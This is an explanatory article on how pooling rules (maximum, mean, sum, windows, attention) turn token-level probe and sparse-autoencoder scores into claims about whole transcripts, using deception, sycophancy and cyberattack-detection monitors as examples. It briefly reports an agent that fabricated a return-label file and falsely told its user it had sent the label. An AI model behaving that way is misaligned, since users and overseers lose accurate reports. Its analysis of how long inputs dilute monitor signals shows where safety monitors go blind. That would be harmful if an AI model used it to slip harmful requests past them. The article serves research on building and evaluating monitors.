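# From Token-Level Features to Claims About Whole Transcripts: How Pooling Shapes What Activations Show About Model Behavior

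## How does a reading on single tokens become a claim about a whole transcript?

Pooling combines measurements taken inside a language model, one for each word or piece of a word in a text, into a single value for the whole text. Researchers pool because models process text in small units, while people ask about whole responses, conversations or collections of texts. For example, they may ask whether the assistant lied to its user, whether one model hedges more than another, or whether a habit spread during training. An analyst can take the largest measurement, the average or the total. These rules can rank the same texts differently, so the choice of rule can change a conclusion about a model's behavior.

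### Tokens, activations and transcripts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or piece of a word. At every token, each layer of the model computes a vector of numbers called an activation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) reports that some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more, and that an activation typically has several thousand entries. Attention, the mechanism that carries information between tokens, works in only one direction in these models, so the activation at the tenth token depends only on the first ten tokens. An activation therefore reflects the preceding text as well as the current token. The word "sent" can have one activation after an error message and another after a confirmation, which is the reason to look at activations even though counting words takes much less computation.

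A transcript is the full text of an interaction. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a software library that runs language models, lists three common roles in a chat: the system prompt, which directs how the model should act and usually comes first; the user's messages; and the assistant's messages, which the model writes. When the model works as an agent, carrying out a task by calling programs, the transcript also contains tool output, such as search results or error messages. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Templates for Chat Models*, language models have no built-in handling of roles, and special control tokens mark where each turn starts. Text given to the model therefore has activations in the same format as text the model wrote.

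### From activation to token score

People can't directly interpret the several thousand numbers in each token's activation. One way to turn them into a usable score is to train a probe, a small classifier, on activations from labeled examples. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, the habit of deferring to a user's mistaken belief. For deception, they used pairs of texts in which the assistant begins to state the same true fact in the same words, but the system prompt describes the assistant as honest in one text and deceptive in the other. Any difference between the activations on those words must come from the system prompt, and the probe learns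 that difference.

A probe covers only the property its makers had in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and covers thousands of properties at once. The motive for it, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, is that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated inputs. An SAE rewrites an activation x as a list h of strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds an approximation x̂ from that list. Training minimizes

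‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the total strength in the list, and λ sets the balance between them. Each place in the list belongs to one feature, an entry in a large dictionary that the SAE builds up during training.

Features come without names. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 65,536 features. To label a feature, they showed a language model ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not, and asked what the activating phrases have in common (for example, "mentions of dogs"). Such a label is a guess from twenty phrases, so to guard against bad labels, they wrote new ones for the 200 top-ranked features before comparing models.

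The strength of a feature at one token, or the output of a probe there, is the token score.

### The chain of inference

Getting from token scores to a statement about behavior takes a series of decisions:

1. A probe or a feature assigns each token a score.
2. The analyst chooses which tokens count.
3. A pooling rule reduces their scores to one value.
4. A threshold separates high values from low ones.
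5. Each document receives a label: it has the property or lacks it.
6. The share of documents with the label gives a frequency for the set.
7. The analyst says something about how the model behaves.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, did most of this in a single experiment. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and a separate model judged whether each agent's report to the user matched the record of its actions. One agent could not forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It wrote its own file under the original filename, emailed that, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The team then ran transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash as a reader model, meaning a model that processes text another model may have written, and trained probes on its activations. A probe scored each of the assistant's tokens,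 and the largest token score became the transcript's score. The team flagged transcripts that scored above a threshold.

Each step from a token score to a claim about a transcript can fail. The score may measure something other than what it is named for. A sycophantic reply and an honest "yes, you are right" look alike, so Bajwa and Poesio made honest agreements 29% of their negative examples, which a probe that had learned only to detect agreement would misclassify. The token's position also matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took probes fitted at the last token of a text, applied them to every token and kept the maximum score. In all six cases, this separated positive from negative texts less well than the last token's score alone.

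The choice of tokens depends on where the property can appear. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio kept only the assistant's words, because the system prompt contained the answer. For high stakes, they kept all three roles, since any speaker can make a conversation serious. They also dropped the control tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example, were identical in both classes and diluted the signal. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model learning the board game Diplomacy. It kept the assistant's tokens and excluded the system prompt, the game's updates and the tool responses. An analyst who includes such text may mistake a property of the prompt for one of the model.

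Pooling discards information by design, and the threshold discards more. One of the four rules that Yan and colleagues used was presence pooling with a threshold of zero, which counts a feature if it is active at all, so one faint activation counts as much as a page of strong ones. Small errors on single tokens can then make the document labels wrong. *Multiple Instance Learning*, a 2016 survey by Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, gives an example from the branch of machine learning that deals with labels for whole collections of items. Suppose one positive item makes a collection positive, and a classifier errs on 1% of the items in every negative collection. It then labels all of those collections positive, even though it is right about 99% of their items.

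Errors in document labels carry over into the frequency. The frequency may also be a poor guide to behavior, because a feature can be active on a passage without influencing what the model wrote. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) stress in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that activation values alone do not establish causation. Activations supplied by a reader model also belong to that reader, which may differ from the model under study.

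### Four kinds of claim

Which of these failures matters depends on whether the analyst wants to claim that a property occurs somewhere in a text, occurs throughout it, characterizes the text as a whole, or is common in a set of texts. These four kinds of claim are easy to confuse.

Fabrication, such as the fake return label, is a property that needs to occur only once for the whole transcript to count as having it, even if the rest is long and free of fabrication. Carbonneau and colleagues call the corresponding rule the standard assumption, under which a collection is positive if it contains at least one positive item.

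Other properties depend on how much evidence accumulates. In the survey's example, a car in a photograph of a road is evidence of a traffic jam, but one car isn't enough to make a jam. *Multiple Instance Learning for ECG Risk Stratification* (2018) describes the contrast as percentage versus existence, and uses percentage because patients with good and bad outcomes differ in how much of the recording is abnormal. A claim that a response is hostile or evasive throughout also depends on how much of the response has that property.

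A property of a whole transcript may not appear on any single token. Der and colleagues give the example of an assistant that names 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the correct answer is 88. Each token in that sentence is unremarkable. When they added up ordinary SAE features over the response, the top features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, and none concerned error. An SAE they had trained on the average activation of each whole turn did have active features for incorrect answers to such puzzles. They picked the example by hand, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that adding up accurate token scores can miss what a user would most care about.

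A property can be common in a set and still be absent from a given member. Yan and colleagues saw this when they asked volunteers to tell early training samples from late ones. One pattern they had found using their features was that the model switched into foreign languages mid-conversation. Telling volunteers about this pattern lowered their accuracy by 28 percentage points. Several of the pairs of short passages the volunteers saw contained no foreign language.

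### Three transcripts

In this invented example, each token in three transcripts gets a score for hostile language. Transcript A has 10 tokens. One scores 9 and the rest score 0. Transcript B has 10 tokens that score 2 each. Transcript C has 40 tokens that score 1 each.

| Transcript | Maximum | Mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one 9, nine 0s | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| B: ten 2s | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| C: forty 1s | 1 | 1 | 40 |

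A ranks first by maximum, B by mean and C by sum, and none of the columns contains an error.

The maximum shows whether hostility occurs anywhere, since it picks out the single outburst in A. The mean comes closest to showing that hostility runs through the text, since B has twice as much of it per token as C, but it is only an approximation. A fourth transcript with one token at 20 and nine at 0 would also have a mean of 2, and *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) notes this ambiguity between steady moderate activity and an occasional large spike. Establishing that B is hostile throughout requires counting how many of its tokens score above a threshold.

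The sum measures the total amount of activation, which can be the right quantity. In work on document search, *Latent Terms* (2026) got slightly better results from sums than from maxima, and attributes this to repeated weak activations adding evidence that a maximum discards. But C has the highest sum because of its length. Its first ten tokens would sum to 10, half of B's total.

None of the columns shows whether any of the three texts is hostile as a whole. The 9 in A might be the reading on an insult that the writer quotes to condemn it.

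How common hostility appears to be in this small set depends on the threshold. With max pooling, one transcript in three counts as hostile at a threshold of 5, two in three at 1.5, and all of them at 0.5.

Hazenoot and colleagues found a similar split in real text, where the pooling rule that was better at detecting a topic was usually worse at measuring how much of the text was about it. They trained probes to recognize environmental, social and governance topics in financial sentences, then assembled ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic. For each of twelve combinations of model and topic, they had already chosen the pooling rule that best classified single sentences, which was the maximum or the last token in eleven cases. But the mean-pooled score followed the number of on-topic sentences more closely in ten of the twelve, with rank correlations between 0.82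 and 0.93 across all twelve.

### Ranking and error rates

Researchers usually grade a pooled score by its AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose a model lied in four transcripts, which score 9, 7, 4 and 2, and was honest in five, which score 5, 3, 1, 1 and 0. The lying transcript scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of one lying and one honest transcript, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a lower value means the ranking is reversed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* reports a drop in AUROC when probes fitted at the last token are used to score every token. The drop reached 0.10 on truthfulness, or ten more pairs in every hundred ranked in the wrong order.

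AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. To act on the scores or count anything, an analyst needs a threshold. Each threshold has a false negative rate (the share of positive cases missed) and a false positive rate (the share of negative cases flagged). At a threshold of 6, the example has a false negative rate of 50%, because the transcripts at 4 and 2 are missed, and a false positive rate of zero. At 3.5, the rates are 25% and 20%. The AUROC is 0.85 in both cases. If the rates at 3.5 held in a set of 1,000 transcripts with 20 lies, the detector would flag 15 lying transcripts and 196 honest ones. Someone who counted every flagged transcript as a lie would report that the model lies 21% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

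*AgentDecept* shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most positive transcripts when its threshold allows few false alarms. On 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without, the probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, close to perfect. When Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe went off on 1% of neutral turns, it caught 7 of the 37 positive transcripts (18.9%). It caught 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. Because they counted false alarms per turn and detections per transcript, even the 1% setting is less strict than it sounds. Agent transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns, and if false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of harmless transcripts of that length would contain at least one at that setting. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower the figure.

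## What does each pooling rule measure, and how does length change it?

Max pooling becomes less reliable on longer transcripts because the detector has more tokens on which to misfire. Mean pooling also becomes less reliable, because it averages a brief signal with more tokens that lack it. Basic probability theory gives the size of both effects.

### The rules

In the formulas below, a text has n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ.

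| Rule | Pooled score | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 if any sᵢ > τ, otherwise 0 | Whether the score ever passes the threshold τ |
| Maximum | max(s₁, …, sₙ) | The strongest single reading |
| Sum | s₁ + … + sₙ | The total amount |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | The amount per token |
| Last token | sₙ | The reading at the end of the text |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ wᵢsᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/φ) | An average in which high scores count for more |
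| Attention-weighted | Σ aᵢsᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ) | An average whose weights come from a second learned score, qᵢ |
| Windowed | The largest mean of w neighboring scores | The strongest sustained passage |
| Exponential moving average | The largest eₜ, where eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)eₜ₋₁ and e₀ = 0 | The strongest recent stretch, with older tokens fading out |

Presence is the maximum with a threshold applied, so length affects both in the same way. The sum is the mean times the number of tokens, so the two can rank texts differently only when the texts differ in length.

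The last-token rule uses only the activation at the final position, without combining values across tokens. It works if attention has carried the relevant information forward to that position, which is not guaranteed. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the signal for whether a statement is true often appears at other positions.

Softmax weighting lies between the maximum and the mean. A temperature φ near zero gives nearly all the weight to the top score, and a very large φ gives every token nearly the same weight. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) sets φ to 5. *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (McFee, Salamon and Bello, 2018) instead learns how strongly to favor high scores during training, with one extra parameter for each type of sound.

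Attention weighting separates how much a token matters from what it indicates. McKenzie and colleagues show why this can help and how it can go wrong. In one example, the word "jammer" had a high score for high stakes, but the largest weights fell on "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the text as low-stakes. The research group EleutherAI adds a learned preference for early or late positions. Last-token pooling is the special case where the preference for late positions is infinite, so all the weight falls on the final token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses several sets of weights at once. Its MultiMax variant replaces each weighted average with a plain maximum and adds up the maxima.

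Published probes use short windows. McKenzie and colleagues averaged over 40 tokens, and Kramár and colleagues over 10. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that blocks requests for help with weapons. During training, token scores are averaged over a sliding window so that one spuriously high score cannot flag a whole text.

An exponential moving average also smooths but stores only one number, which is convenient when the detector runs as the model writes. If the noise is independent across tokens, it smooths about as much as a window of (2 − α)/α tokens, where α is the weight on the newest token. The α of 0.5 that Kramár and colleagues used corresponds to 3 tokens, and an α of 0.1 to 19.

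These formulas pool scores, but an analyst can also pool the activations and score the result. With a linear probe and a mean, the order makes no difference, because the average of the scores equals the score of the average. Bajwa and Poesio score first, which also gives them a heat map of the individual tokens. With a maximum, the order can change the score substantially. Hazenoot and colleagues take the largest value of each entry separately, so the pooled vector may not match any token in the text. For example, if two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the probe adds the two entries, each token scores 3, but the pooled vector (3, 3) scores 6.

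*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) measured how the order of pooling and transforming tokens affects probes for hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. When the maximum was taken first, it did worse than the mean in nine of twelve settings. When a small network transformed each token before pooling, the maximum did better in all twelve. In one setting its AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed. "Max pooling" can therefore refer to two procedures that performed differently in these tests. With SAE features, the order matters even for the mean, because an SAE's encoder is not linear.

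### Learning token scores from labels on whole texts

Probe training data rarely has a label for every token. Cunningham and colleagues had one harmful-or-not label for each exchange between a user and the assistant, but their probe has to make a prediction at every token so that the system can stop a response partway through. This is multiple-instance learning, in which each labeled collection (here, a text) is called a bag and its items (here, tokens) are called instances.

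The pooling rule connects the two levels and determines which tokens the probe learns from. Each small training step moves a text's pooled score toward its label. The push on a token's score is proportional to the derivative of the pooled score with respect to that score. For the mean over n tokens, this derivative is 1/n at every token, while for the maximum it is 1 at the highest-scoring token and 0 everywhere else.

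Suppose a text has 200 tokens and a lie takes up ten of them. Training through the mean raises the scores of all 200, including the 190 outside the lie. Training on harmless texts lowers many of those scores again, but the mean itself doesn't distinguish the lie from the rest of the text. Training through the maximum raises only the highest-scoring token. If that token is in the lie, the probe learns from a relevant token, though the other nine are ignored. If it is elsewhere, the probe learns to treat an unrelated token as a sign of lying. This mistake is common early in training because, as McFee and colleagues point out, the scores are then essentially random, so the highest-scoring token is too. They describe max pooling as sensitive to its starting point and generally unstable.

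Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions*, measured both failures in sound recordings, where they could check the answer. They trained networks on about 50,000 ten-second clips with labels such as "bus" or "bicycle" but no times, then tested how well the networks detected when each sound occurred. The network trained with max pooling found 27.7% of the one-second segments containing a sound, and 49.0% of its detections were correct. The network trained with mean pooling found 48.5% of the segments, but 36.0% of its detections were correct. The best balance came from weighting each moment by its own score, which pushes high scores up and low scores down in positive clips. That network found 42.0% of the segments, and 45.6% of its detections were correct.

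The same experiment shows why heat maps from attention-weighted probes can mislead. In one clip without a bus, the attention network correctly predicted no bus, but it did so by putting its weight on moments with low bus scores. Several other moments still had high scores, because training does little to lower scores that carry little weight. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) notes that, in general, nothing constrains attention weights to follow the assumption that one positive instance makes a bag positive. The token scores of such a probe can therefore be wrong even when it classifies whole texts correctly.

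Developers of deployed systems combine the rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a classifier whose training moves gradually between two objectives. In one, every token predicts the label of the whole text, which makes training stable. In the other, the running maximum predicts the label, which matches how the system cuts off a response. In its successor, Cunningham and colleagues used softmax weights, so the probe learns mostly from the tokens that matter for the label and is free to call the opening of a text harmless even when the text later becomes harmful.

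In *The Trilemma of Truth*, a multiple-instance probe outperformed one trained only on last tokens, with few exceptions. This result is relevant to the drop in AUROC when last-token probes score every token. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes, that drop does not show that probes fitted on all tokens would do worse. A pooling rule may perform poorly because the probe was not trained for the way it is used.

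### Dilution and false alarms

To isolate the effect of length, suppose each token's score is independent noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In texts with the property, ten tokens score 4 higher than they otherwise would.

The mean of n such scores has a standard error of 1/√n, and the ten shifted tokens raise the mean by 40/n, or 40/√n standard errors. That is 2.8 standard errors in a text of 200 tokens and 0.4 in a text of 10,000, which is too small to distinguish from noise even though the shift on each of the ten tokens is the same.

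The maximum has the opposite problem. One noise score exceeds 4 with probability 0.0000317, and the chance that at least one of n does is

1 − (1 − 0.0000317)ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is 0.6% for 200 tokens, 27% for 10,000 and practically 100% for a million. Some texts are about that long in practice. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on inputs that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A developer who sets the threshold on short texts and then applies it to long ones will see many more false alarms.

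Raising the threshold with length repairs this at a moderate cost. The next table holds false alarms at 1% of texts for both rules.

| | 200 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal in the mean, in standard errors | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Signals caught by the mean | 69% | 3% | 1% |
| Noise texts with a maximum above 4 | 0.6% | 27% | nearly 100% |
| Maximum's threshold for 1% false alarms | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
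| Signals caught by the maximum at that threshold | over 99% | 92% | 42% |

The maximum degrades much more slowly than the mean as texts get longer, because its threshold grows only like √(2 ln n), while the total signal the mean needs grows like √n. For the mean to catch half of the ten-token signals in a 10,000-token text, each of the ten tokens would need a shift of about 23. But the slow growth of the maximum's threshold depends on the scores following a bell curve, where extreme values are very rare. If a probe gives extreme scores more often than that, the threshold has to rise faster.

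At any one length, the sum and the mean carry the same information, but they fail differently when a threshold set on 200-token texts is applied to a text of 10,000 tokens. The sum's noise grows with length, so about 37% of noise texts cross the old threshold. The mean's noise shrinks, so false alarms disappear, but so do detections, because the shifted tokens raise the mean by only 0.004 and the threshold is 0.16. A developer who monitors only false alarms would think the mean was working well. SAE feature strengths are never negative, so any steady background also adds to the sum with every token, as it did in transcript C.

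Softmax weighting also dilutes the signal as a text gets longer. McFee and colleagues prove that when scores lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is 1, no token's weight can exceed e/(e + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens. In a 200-token text that limit is 1.3%, compared with an equal share of 0.5%, so the rule behaves much like a mean. The scores in the example have no upper limit, so high-scoring tokens can take most of the weight in a short text. At a temperature of 1, the ten shifted tokens get about 70% of the weight in 200 tokens, but only 5% in 10,000 and 0.05% in a million.

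Attention weights can be more concentrated, because a probe can learn weight scores qᵢ of any size. But for ten of n tokens to hold half the total weight, their scores must exceed those of the other tokens (assumed equal) by ln((n − 10)/10), which is 2.9 for 200 tokens, 6.9 for 10,000 and 11.5 for a million. Training on short texts doesn't require a probe to learn a gap of 11.5, and measurements on long inputs confirm that this can matter.

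### Why a window helps, and what correlation takes away

If the ten shifted tokens are next to each other, a 10-token window detects them at any of these lengths. The average of ten noise scores has a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32, and the window that covers the signal averages about 4. That is 12.6 standard deviations above zero, compared with 4 for a single shifted token. With a threshold of 2, noise alone would trigger an alarm in at most about 1 in 8,000 texts of a million tokens, and the rule would almost never miss the signal.

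The window doesn't need to be exactly as long as the passage. If a window of w tokens covers all ten, the signal is 40/√w standard deviations, which is 10 for w = 16 and 6.3 for w = 40. At w = n, this is the result for the mean over the whole text. A moving average reaches about 11 standard deviations by the end of the passage with an α of 0.1, and about 7 with an α of 0.5. But if the ten tokens are far apart, each window contains only one of them and has an average near 0.4, which is hard to distinguish from noise.

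The gain also depends on the noise averaging out across tokens. Neighboring tokens in a real text share a topic, a speaker and most of their context, so their noise may be correlated and average out less. If every pair of tokens in a window of w tokens has noise correlation r, the variance of the window's average is (1 + (w − 1)r)/w instead of 1/w. With r at 0.5, the signal in a 10-token window falls from 12.6 standard deviations to 5.4.

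An extreme case shows how correlation affects the other rules. Suppose the noise comes in runs of ten identical values and the signal covers exactly one run. A text of 10,000 tokens then contains only 1,000 independent draws, so noise crosses a threshold of 4 in 3% of texts instead of 27%. But the ten shifted tokens also rise or fall together, so all of them miss the threshold half the time, whereas with independent noise at least one almost always crossed it. The signal in the mean of a 200-token text drops from 2.8 standard errors to 0.9. A 10-token window is no better than a single token, because averaging ten identical noise values removes no noise.

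In practice, false alarms often come from the content of the text rather than from chance. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe classified a harmless question about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because it contained the word "emergency", and that removing the word changed the classification. Pooling over a window can suppress a high score from one such token, but not the sustained high scores from a biologist's paragraph in which every sentence mentions a pathogen.

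He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, address this by averaging the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows instead of taking only the highest. They also add a training penalty for uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two changes together raised the share of harmful exchanges caught by about 36% relative to strong earlier probes. However, the formula allows the eight windows to overlap. A single spike raises the scores of up to sixteen windows by the same amount, so one token may be responsible for all eight top scores.

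### Presence rises with length

Presence pooling is common with SAE features, and length distorts it without any noise in the scores. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, independently, in everything a model writes. The chance that it appears at least once in n tokens is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

or 18% for 200 tokens and 86% for 2,000. An analyst comparing a terse model with a wordy one would find the feature in 18% of one model's responses and 86% of the other's, and might report a large difference in behavior. Per token, the two models are identical.

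If activity were independent across tokens, the analyst could correct for length by converting a presence rate P at length n into a per-token rate of 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n), which gives 1 in 1,000 in both cases. But features tend to follow topics, so they come in bursts. If the same feature is active for ten tokens at a time, with the same overall rate, it appears in about 2% of 200-token texts and 18% of 2,000-token texts. The per-token rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how many texts contain a feature. Comparing responses of similar length, or excerpts of equal size, avoids having to guess how bursty the feature is.

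### Rare and weak signals

A window suits shifted tokens that are together in a passage of roughly known length. For scattered signals whose number is unknown, Donoho and Jin (2004) give the central result on what can be detected, in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*. One of their motivating cases is a hidden radio transmission that slightly raises the power at a few unknown frequencies.

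Their model has n independent scores with bell-curve noise. A fraction n^(−β) of them, which is n^(1−β) scores, is shifted up by √(2r ln n). A larger β makes the signal rarer, and a larger r makes it stronger. The largest of n noise scores lies near √(2 ln n), so when r is below 1, a typical shifted score does not stand out from the noise. As n grows, detection becomes either reliable or hopeless depending on whether r exceeds a boundary, and three ranges follow:

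- When β is below 1/2, sums suffice. In a related regression problem, Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, show that a test based on a sum of squares is essentially optimal there.
- When β is 3/4 or more, the maximum is optimal. It succeeds if r exceeds (1 − √(1 − β))², and below that value every test fails.
- Between 1/2 and 3/4, neither is optimal. Detection is possible whenever r exceeds β − 1/2, but the maximum needs a stronger signal than that, and Fisher's method, a classical way of adding up evidence from many tests, fails throughout the range.

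In a text of 10,000 tokens, an analyst can add up the scores if more than 100 tokens are shifted, while the maximum is best if 10 or fewer are. Between those limits, for example at 30 shifted tokens, both rules waste information. The example's ten tokens correspond to a β of 0.57 in a text of 200 tokens, 0.75 in 10,000 and 0.83 in a million. Adding irrelevant text around a fixed passage therefore raises β toward the range where the maximum is best.

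For the middle range, Donoho and Jin use higher criticism, an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. The useful quantity is the excess of significant results over the number expected by chance. Higher criticism computes it at every level and keeps the largest excess:

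1. Turn each score into a p-value, the chance that noise alone would score at least as high.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎.
3. Among the smaller p-values (often the lower half), find the largest value of √n (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).

Here i/n is the share of scores at least as high as the i-th highest, and p₍ᵢ₎ is the share that noise would produce. This statistic works wherever any test can, and using it doesn't require knowing β or r in advance. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) notes that it is also optimal when signals are common.

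In Donoho and Jin's simulation, which is at the edge of the middle range, 1,000 of a million scores were shifted by 2.04. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the sum would detect this signal about 39% of the time and the maximum about 17%. Counting the scores above 4.08 gives stronger evidence. This threshold is twice the shift and, according to the theory, the most informative one for a signal this weak. Noise alone puts about 23 scores above it, give or take 5, and the shifted scores add about 21. The excess is more than four standard deviations, although no single score stands out and the average hardly moves.

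The guarantees hold only as n grows without limit, and they can take effect very slowly. For a signal with r = 0.05 and β = 1/2, which is detectable in theory, Donoho and Jin calculate that the expected excess is still below the approximate critical value at ten billion observations. Step 1 also requires knowing what noise looks like. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the theory far beyond the bell curve, but the analyst still has to supply the correct noise distribution. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) reports a p-value of about 0.00005 for a signal in leukemia data under theoretical noise, and about 0.01 when the noise is estimated by shuffling the data. For a probe, the equivalent is to measure the noise on texts that lack the property.

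The most important assumption for language models is that the scores are independent. The theory also assumes that the signals are scattered among them at random, and tokens violate both assumptions. Correlated noise produces clumps of high scores, which higher criticism would count as many separate pieces of evidence. Because sorting discards the order of the tokens, higher criticism gives ten high scores the same value whether they fall in one sentence or are spread over a book. It therefore can't make use of the fact that a lie or a dangerous instruction occupies a continuous passage, as a window can. The borders at 100 and 10 tokens are a guide to how the sum and the maximum compare on scattered signals, but they can't be used as error rates for a real transcript.

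## How do probes fare when the harmful part of a long input is small?

When a short harmful request is surrounded by hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, a mean-pooled probe misses nearly every attack. A probe that takes a plain maximum can flag almost half of harmless inputs. Taking the highest average over short windows avoids most errors of both kinds. Kramár and colleagues found this with probes they built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks in user inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

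### A harmful request in 900,000 tokens of code

The team trained its probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, with single-prompt attacks under 10,000 tokens each. It tested them on inputs close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. To build the harmless inputs, the team took coding requests from user traffic, had Gemini recall several code repositories related to each request, and put this code before or after the request. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To build the attacks, it put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just ahead of the last repository. A 100-token request would make up about 1/9,000 of an input that long.

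For each design, the team trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a validation set that contained no long inputs. They also used this set to choose the threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack.

Each cell in the table gives the share of attacks missed, then the share of harmless inputs flagged. "Hard maximum" is the MultiMax rule, which adds up several maxima. "Windowed attention" takes the attention-weighted average of each 10-token window and keeps the highest.

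| Pooling in training | Pooling at use | Short inputs | Long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Mean | 13.69% / 1.05% | 99.13% / 0.5% |
| Mean | Moving average | 11.37% / 1.01% | 1.73% / 13.55% |
| Attention | Attention | 9.98% / 0.3% | 87.88% / 0.0% |
| Attention | Hard maximum | 8.35% / 1.88% | 0.0% / 43.97% |
| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 15.31% / 0.3% | 0.4% / 7.76% |
| Windowed attention | Windowed attention | 8.58% / 0.7% | 3.03% / 1.23% |
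| Windowed attention | Hard maximum | 8.12% / 0.5% | 1.73% / 1.85% |
| Attention, with long training inputs | Attention | 9.40% / 0.6% | 1.34% / 1.17% |

The probes look fairly similar on short inputs. On long ones, the mean probe's false alarms fell by half and its detection rate fell almost to zero, as expected when averaging over many tokens dilutes the signal from a small harmful part. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which this probe caught two.

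The hard maximum caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs, up from 1.88% of the short ones. Independent errors would have produced a larger increase. If the short harmless prompts were 10,000 tokens long, a 1.88% false alarm rate on each stretch of that length would lead the probe to flag 82% of 900,000-token inputs, and the predicted figure would be higher if the prompts were shorter. So the false alarms seem to cluster in certain inputs, probably because of what the code is about. The same calculation predicts 47% for the windowed probe, which flagged only 1.23%.

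In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of the attacks in long inputs and raised no false alarms. This contradicts their statement that attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs. Dilution would cause such misses, and in the same passage as that statement, they recommend the maximum because it prevents dilution.

An attention probe can handle long inputs if it has seen some in training. Short texts do not train it to produce the large differences in weight that long ones require. Training on long inputs reduced its error rates to 1.34% / 1.17%, but cost 22 times as much, mainly because activations for million-token inputs do not fit in the memory of the training hardware. The windowed probe did almost as well after training only on short texts. The small difference between the two probes means little because the team seems to have scored them on different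 test sets. The long-trained probe's error rates do not fit the number of inputs used to test the windowed probe.

A short request in a long input is also easy to miss without pooling. When prompted to classify the same inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash had errors of 6.06% / 0.7%, and the smaller Flash Lite had errors of 55.41% / 0.2%.

A single summary number can hide all of this. Kramár and colleagues also combined the errors on nine kinds of test input into one weighted average. The mean probe has a lower weighted error (6.18%) than the moving-average probe (8.63%), even though it caught only two long attacks and the moving-average probe missed only four. It ranks higher because the average weights false alarms heavily. That weighting may suit a product with millions of honest users, but a reader who saw only the average would not learn that the mean probe offers almost no protection on long inputs.

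### When training and use have different pooling rules

The mean and moving-average probes are linear, while the others first pass each activation through a small network. So the cleanest comparisons are between rows of the table with the same training.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for low-compute ways to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. They found that linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. The moving-average probe also comes from that work and was meant to help with long inputs. It is trained like an ordinary mean probe and differs only in how it pools when used. In the Gemini tests, this change alone moved the errors on long inputs from 99.13% / 0.5% to 1.73% / 13.55%.

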